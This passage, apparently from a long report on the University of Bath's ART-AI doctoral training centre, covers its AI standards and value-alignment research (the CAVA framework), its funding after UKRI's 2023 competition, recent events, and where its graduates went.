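Some of the people drafting those standards work at Bath. James Davenport leads a working group of the joint committee on AI standards run by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out the part of the Act that covers data, which requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", among other things. An engineer cannot test whether a diagnostic tool's training data is representative enough without knowing, for example, how many patients over 80 it should include, or at least how to work that out.

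Julian Padget, who supervised Morgan, also had a project funded by EPSRC from 22 July to 30 August 2025, for a working group meeting in Vienna of CEN, the European standards body. The University of Bath lists ART-AI among the units involved, but its record doesn't give the group's name or subject. Padget may have been working on AI standards too, but CEN covers many other subjects.

### Rules that a computer can check

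Padget and De Vos have long been interested in normative reasoning, which means getting a computer to work out what a set of rules permits, requires and forbids as events unfold. They helped develop InstAL, a language for writing such rules.

A hospital lends brain scans to research teams. A team that downloads the scans must delete them by day 30. If it does not, it is in breach and loses permission to download more.

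| Day | Event | What the computer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team downloads the scans | The team must delete them by day 30 |
| 30 | The deadline passes with no deletion on record | The team is in breach of the first condition |
| 30 | The breach takes effect | The team loses permission to download |
| 35 | The team downloads more scans | This is a second breach, because the team has no permission |

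If the team asks why it is in trouble on day 35, the computer can trace the reasons back through the table. The download broke the rules because permission had ended, permission had ended because of the missed deadline, and the deadline applied because of the download on day 1. Each step cites a written rule and a recorded event. Unlike a list of Shapley credits, this answer identifies the rule the team broke.

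The rules settle what follows when people or software misbehave, but they do not physically stop the team from downloading. The computer relies on the record, so it would still show a team as in breach if the team deleted the scans on day 29 but forgot to log it. A rule such as "treat patients fairly" is also harder to write in logic than "delete by day 30".

### From policy text to values

In his PhD, McKinlay tried to deal with instructions of the second kind. ART-AI's student list describes his project as being about estimating the preferences of opaque agents, but his finished thesis, *CAVA for Value Alignment* (2026), builds an explicit model of values that people can read. CAVA stands for Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment.

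He began with a survey of what other researchers mean by value alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers, 85 of them in full. They found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably and often didn't define alignment. They propose distinguishing the three terms. Values are the most abstract, goals are those values applied to a particular situation, and preferences are priorities between options or outcomes. The search stopped in November 2023, so the survey largely predates recent work on language models. One person did all the coding, so the groupings reflect a single reader's judgement.

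The thesis joins two systems into a pipeline called CAVA Bodega. The first, CAVA Press, uses neural networks to extract value concepts from policy documents, since large language models can read far more text than a person could. It probably grew out of McKinlay's two-week visit to Umeå University in Sweden. His account of the visit, *Jack McKinlay at Umeå University, Sweden*, describes using language models to work out the values underlying a policy. The second system, CAVA Reasoning, uses a model of values to decide what to do. It contains no neural network, so a person can follow every step.

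### From values to a decision

In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues use a garden sprinkler to explain the reasoning stage. The sprinkler can turn on or stay off. Its designers want it to keep the garden watered (a value they call functioning) and to avoid wasting water (conservation).

Nobody can measure a value directly, so the model links each one to a feature of the world that a sensor could detect. Functioning depends on whether the garden is watered, and conservation depends on whether the sprinkler uses any water. The designers specify which state of each feature is better and rank functioning above conservation. Both values feed into a "root value", which lets the model compare them without a definition of what they have in common.

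The computer then builds arguments. An argument consists of an option $o$, a feature $f$ that the option affects, and a chain of values leading from the feature to the root $r$:

$$\bigl(o,\ f,\ \langle f, v_1, \ldots, r\rangle\bigr)$$

One argument can attack another where their chains meet, unless the stated priorities favour the other argument. An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it. This is stricter than Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation, in which other arguments can defend it.

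With two options and two features, there are four arguments:

| Argument | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on, because of the effect on the garden | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Stay off, because of the effect on the garden | Rejected | Acceptable |
| Turn on, because of the effect on water use | Rejected | Rejected |
| Stay off, because of the effect on water use | Rejected | Acceptable |

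In dry weather the only acceptable argument is for turning on. The case for saving water fails because functioning has priority.

The researchers call rain a context, meaning a set of changes to the model that applies under stated conditions. When it rains, the garden gets watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and functioning no longer has priority. Turning the sprinkler on still has one acceptable argument in its favour, so it is "credulously" acceptable, or worth considering. Staying off does just as well for the garden and better for water use, so it is "sceptically" acceptable. This is the stronger verdict, so the sprinkler stays off.

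The example depends on the second change. If the designers told the system only that rain waters the garden, and left the priority in place, the arguments about the garden would cancel each other out but still defeat the argument for saving water. By the paper's definitions, both options would be sceptically acceptable, and the system would have no reason to leave the sprinkler off in the rain. Most people who rank one value above another would still want the lower one to break a tie, but in CAVA the designers have to foresee the tie and write a context for it.

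A more specific context overrides a more general one, which is why rain overrides the default. But the published rules do not determine which ranking applies when two contexts conflict and neither is more specific. For example, the designers might write one context for heatwaves that puts functioning first and another for water shortages that puts conservation first, and a heatwave and a shortage could then coincide.

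### How well it works

The workshop paper tests only the sprinkler and leaves a software version for later. McKinlay's thesis, for which Bath awarded the PhD in April 2026, did produce working software and public datasets. The abstract of *CAVA for Value Alignment* doesn't report how accurately CAVA Press extracts values or how often people agree with the final decisions. Extraction accuracy matters more, because the reasoning stage assumes the values it receives are correct.

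The abstract also calls CAVA Bodega "the first complete pipeline" from policy text to value-aligned decisions with explanations. The explanations are important to this claim because *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024) had already described a fully automatic pipeline that starts from a document. It breaks the text into chunks, has a large language model write training examples from them, and trains another model on these examples to follow the document's values. Those values end up spread across the trained model's parameters, so nobody can look up which one led to a given answer. McKinlay's version keeps the values in a structure that people can inspect and correct.

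That advantage has a limit. One of the main findings McKinlay presents in the thesis is that having some interpretable parts does not make a system explainable as a whole. For example, if CAVA Press misread a council's water policy as putting conservation first, the reasoning stage would leave the garden to die and give a clear, logically valid explanation based on a priority the council never had. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the extracted values with the original policy, without being able to follow how the system extracted them.

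### Values that people dispute

Even a perfect reading of the policy would not settle whether the policy is right, or for whom. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) argues that nobody can centrally define a single set of values that is legitimate for all people in all contexts. It proposes letting communities define their own values and challenge how systems apply them. A council's housing policy, for example, affects tenants, landlords and people on the waiting list, who would probably rank the same values differently.

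McKinlay and his co-authors largely accept this. In their review, they define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. They also criticise their own field for concentrating on how to get a system to follow values and neglecting whose values it should follow. CAVA allows for some disagreement, since designers can leave two values unranked if they think there is no common measure for them. In the workshop paper, the model still represents a single agent, and combining several people's values is future work. According to the thesis abstract, the finished framework can reason across "diverse stakeholders". That is a step forward, but software cannot make a compromise legitimate to the people who lose by it.

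*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes two further objections. The first is that a system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's, so institutions need aligning too. This applies to CAVA whenever its values come from the operator's own policy documents, and it is a good argument for having people like Gray and Morgan in the same centre as McKinlay. The second is that unstructured text and preference orderings represent values poorly. CAVA starts from unstructured text and relies on preference orderings, but it also records which value each preference serves and when it applies.

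*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) argues that no one can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so it can never be fully aligned. McKinlay's definition of alignment as a process already allows for this, but it means someone has to keep adding contexts as new situations come up. That seems manageable for a sprinkler or a system that applies one housing policy, but with a chatbot that millions of people use for anything they like, the designers would always be behind.

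## After the last publicly funded intake, and where the graduates went

Dan Beechey, Jack McKinlay and Joshua Tenn earned their doctorates more than two years after UKRI last funded a new intake at ART-AI. In the centre's annual report for 2023–24, Eamonn O'Neill called the students who arrived in autumn 2023 "our final cohort". Six more students joined in 2024 and seven in 2025, but Bath was not among the winners of UKRI's next competition for AI training centres.

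### The 2023 competition

UKRI offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres, each admitting five cohorts from autumn 2024. Existing centres could apply to continue, but UKRI promised to treat their applications the same as those for new centres and to give reviewers no information about how existing centres had performed. ART-AI's record since 2019 would have counted only to the extent that Bath described it in a bid.

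The rules suited Bath in other ways. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of seven priority areas, and the minimum size for a centre was the same as in 2018.

In April 2023, UKRI's panels chose 32 outline bids to go forward as full proposals. UKRI (2023) lists the team behind each bid, and none had a member from Bath. Of the 14 universities that won centres in 2018, only Bath and Sheffield are missing from the teams. The list covers only successful outlines, so Bath may have submitted one that failed or none at all.

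UKRI announced 12 winning bids on the eve of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Nine of the 14 universities from the earlier round, including Bath, University College London and Leeds, had no part in any of them. Edinburgh, Imperial, Bristol and Southampton led winning bids, and Cambridge was a partner in one.

Bath's subject had also become more popular. Four of the 32 outlines had "responsible" in their titles. Edinburgh's, on language technology, won funding, but those from King's College London, Glasgow and Nottingham did not. Glasgow's plan was a lot like ART-AI's. Its 53 students would take a taught first year that mixed computing with the social sciences, medicine and the arts, and then spend three years on research. UKRI still funded this kind of training at some centres in neighbouring areas, such as York's on the safety of autonomous systems.

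### Thirteen more students

The 2024 and 2025 cohorts are about half the size of the earlier ones, which averaged 12 students. ART-AI's student list does not give each student's funder, and in February 2026 the University of Bath still named only the original UKRI grant as the centre's funding. On its original terms, that grant runs out in September 2027, but students who arrived in 2024 will not finish a four-year course until 2028. At least part of the money for these cohorts must come from elsewhere, probably the university, outside partners or supervisors' own research grants.

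The research topics have changed too. Under the rule used for the first five cohorts, one of the 13 new thesis titles is classed as explainability (on interpretable video models), and none is clearly about governance or society. The closest is a project on the incentives of AI agents. Five of the 13 are about brain interfaces or rehabilitation, including two on robotic help for people relearning to walk.

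Thirteen titles are too few to establish a shift away from governance topics. If each new student had been as likely as the earlier ones to choose such a topic, about one in five, there would still be a 6% chance that none of them did. But such a shift would make sense if places now depend on which supervisors have project funding, since engineering and medical projects tend to attract more of it than studies of regulation. A centre that admits mainly engineers and programmers would find it harder to offer the mixed cohorts it was set up to provide.

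It is unclear whether a 2026 cohort started. Mapping the Arts and Humanities listed 2025 as the most recent intake, but it last updated its entry in July 2026, before new students would have arrived. At the start of December, the latest stories in ART-AI's *News & Insights*, which went back to the summer, did not mention a new cohort. ART-AI had published a welcome to its fifth cohort in 2023, so the lack of a similar post is some evidence that no cohort started, though a small intake could easily have gone unannounced.

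In April 2026 the university advertised for a second centre manager to share the job with the current one for about three days a week. According to the University of Bath's *Centre Manager CDT* (2026), the new manager would "pursue additional funding for the Centre" and build relationships with partners who might provide some. The contract was for about 22 months, until roughly spring 2028, which is after the original end of the UKRI grant but more than a year before the 2025 cohort is due to finish. Bath was therefore paying for time to find new funding without committing itself to a permanent centre.

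### What the centre does now

With fewer new students, ART-AI has been sharing some of its activities with other centres. On 28 and 29 October 2025 it held a conference in Bath with two centres from the 2018 round, the King's College London centre in safe and trusted AI and the Exeter centre in environmental intelligence. Both universities had reached the last 32 in 2023 but did not win. The conference offered students a much larger group of peers than a cohort of six or seven can. ART-AI's *The 2025 UKRI Inter AI CDT Conference* (2025) reports over 120 attendees and more than 40 student posters.

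Students ran several of the sessions, including one led by ART-AI students on what happens to wages and inequality if income becomes concentrated in companies that automate most of their work. In another, a manager from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explained how its research informs policy. Charles Larkin chaired a policy panel that included the chair of the Irish parliament's committee on AI.

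Caitlin Bentley, of King's College London, ran a workshop on how technical researchers and social scientists can disagree about the quality of the same work, a difficulty that any centre like ART-AI faces. Technical researchers may value a new method that has no application yet, while social scientists may care more about how AI affects society, and a student with supervisors from both groups has to satisfy both.

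AI Challenge Day, the centre's annual meeting with industry, went ahead on 26 January 2026 with six discussion topics. Academics or ART-AI students hosted four of them, so companies played a smaller part than might be expected at an industry event. One outside host, Lena Chauhan of Rise IQ, asked how schools could teach children to use AI responsibly when technology companies are already supplying the lessons. Another topic came from an investment bank that wanted simulators to help young people understand compound interest and risk.

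Joseph Marvin Imperial, from the 2022 cohort, chose an awkward topic for a doctoral training centre. According to ART-AI, people at his table discussed how much of research and peer review AI could take over, and what a PhD would be worth in 50 years if it did. That may happen in less than 50 years.

The centre's most distinctive recent work is on AI and religion. Larkin and Malcolm Brown, the former Church of England ethicist on the advisory board, organised a workshop at Lambeth Palace Library in June 2024 on what theology could add to AI ethics. They held a larger meeting on 20 January 2026 at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London home. According to ART-AI's *AI Ethics & Faith Event at Lambeth Palace* (2026), its aim was to bring Jewish and Muslim perspectives into a discussion that had been mainly Christian. The speakers included the Bishop of Oxford, a lecturer in Islamic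 studies, a barrister who teaches Jewish studies and a patent lawyer.

A third meeting, on 16 and 17 November 2026, took as its starting point *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on AI and the human person that Pope Leo XIV had issued in May. The talks included an Islamic account of moral responsibility and a discussion of whether a machine can act as a judge under Jewish law. The organisers wanted to move from moral leadership to action, and ART-AI's *AI, Ethics and Faith after Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) sets out a plan for participants to work on a policy brief on the second day. The brief was to cover how faith communities can help people understand technology and keep control over their own lives. If the brief appears, outsiders will be able to judge its recommendations and see whether anyone adopts them.

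The centre also continues its more routine activities. It held its sixth writing retreat, lasting three days, in summer 2026 and opened it to other computer science students and to a training centre in cyber security. Its home page, *UKRI CDT in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI*, advertised seminars on trustworthy AI and on conversations with AI systems for 30 November and 1 December. All of this information comes from the centre itself, which quotes only favourable comments from participants.

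### How many have finished

By summer 2026, ART-AI had announced 19 doctorates. Elsa Zhong, from the 2019 cohort, was the first to graduate. The centre congratulated seven more students in spring 2025 and another 11 in summer 2026.

| Intake | Students listed | Doctorates announced by spring 2025 | Added by summer 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 2020 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
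| 2021 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 40 | 8 | 11 | 19 |

The programme lasts four years, so the 2019 cohort should have finished in 2023, the 2020 cohort in 2024 and the 2021 cohort in 2025. Nearly two years after the 2020 cohort's fourth year ended, ART-AI had announced doctorates for only half of that cohort.

That may not be as slow as it looks. Students submit a thesis months before they get the degree, because they must first pass an oral examination and often make corrections. Joe Goodier and Damian Ziubroniewicz had evidently passed their examinations by spring 2025, but Bath dates their theses to September and October of that year. The first two cohorts also did much of their early work under pandemic restrictions. Some students may have taken breaks or left, and the student list does not distinguish them from those still writing.

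The centre's announcements are also incomplete. The spring 2025 announcement lists a thesis, "Interpretable Diagnostic Imaging Using Generative Priors", without naming its author. This is almost certainly Goodier, because the announcement points to a member of the 2020 cohort and an ART-AI page from early 2026 describes his research in very similar terms. The same page omits Oscar Bryan, whose thesis on unexploded bombs was in the 2025 announcement. Nineteen is therefore best read as a minimum.

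### Where the graduates went

Three graduates' jobs are on record, one each in government, industry and a university. In October 2025, all three wrote for ART-AI about their work (ART-AI, 2025).

Tory Frame, whose thesis was on improving adults' sleep with AI, was a senior director at the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition and consumer law in Britain. Her teams followed developments in frontier AI, supplied financial and technical analysis for cases, and introduced AI into the authority's own work. While waiting for comments on her thesis, she had worked on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, mainly on how to get organisations to use AI and on Britain's own computing capacity. Few people go straight from a PhD to such a senior post, so her earlier career presumably helped too.

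Mafalda Ribeiro was an applied research scientist at the AI company InstaDeep, where she built models that analyse images of tissue and models that predict the properties of RNA molecules and improve their design. The work is close to her doctorate, which applied machine learning to nerve stimulation, and a graduate of an ordinary biomedical engineering programme might also get such a job.

Elsa Zhong had returned to China as an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. She had led the drafting of the university's framework for governing AI in education and was due to present research on AI governance in the BRICS group of large emerging economies at a United Nations University conference. She had also trained senior managers at a bicycle company to use AI at work. Of the three, her job most closely matches the centre's name, and she credits ART-AI with teaching her to connect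 technology with ethics and society.

These jobs suggest that the training can lead in quite different directions, but ART-AI chose whom to feature, and did so to mark Ada Lovelace Day, which celebrates women in science. Zhong's praise for the centre also appeared on its own website. The announcements of the other 16 doctorates give thesis titles but no employers, so where those graduates work is unconfirmed. Publications give only a little more information about graduates' careers. The University of Bath's records include a February 2026 article by Catriona Gray on what AI governance under the second Trump administration means for workers. It shows that she was still researching governance, but not what job she took after her doctorate.

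In ART-AI's report for 2024–25, O'Neill wrote that graduates were "pursuing successful careers in both industry and academia". The careers of Ribeiro and Zhong fit that description, and Frame's is an example from the public sector, but the statement doesn't show what proportion of graduates went into each.

Those proportions matter for judging a centre like this. The case for training engineers and social scientists together would be much stronger if many graduates went to regulators, standards bodies or the teams that approve new systems than if most went into technical jobs with no say over how their employers use AI. The broad first year might still have made graduates in those technical jobs more careful engineers, but it would be hard to tell.

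An Edinburgh centre from the same 2018 round has published such figures. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* reports that, as of autumn 2025, 42% of graduates from its biomedical AI predecessor had gone into industry, 42% into academia, 11% to research organisations and 5% into healthcare. These percentages would fit a group of just 19 people, split 8, 8, 2 and 1, so a centre with as few graduates as ART-AI can publish a breakdown by sector without naming anyone.
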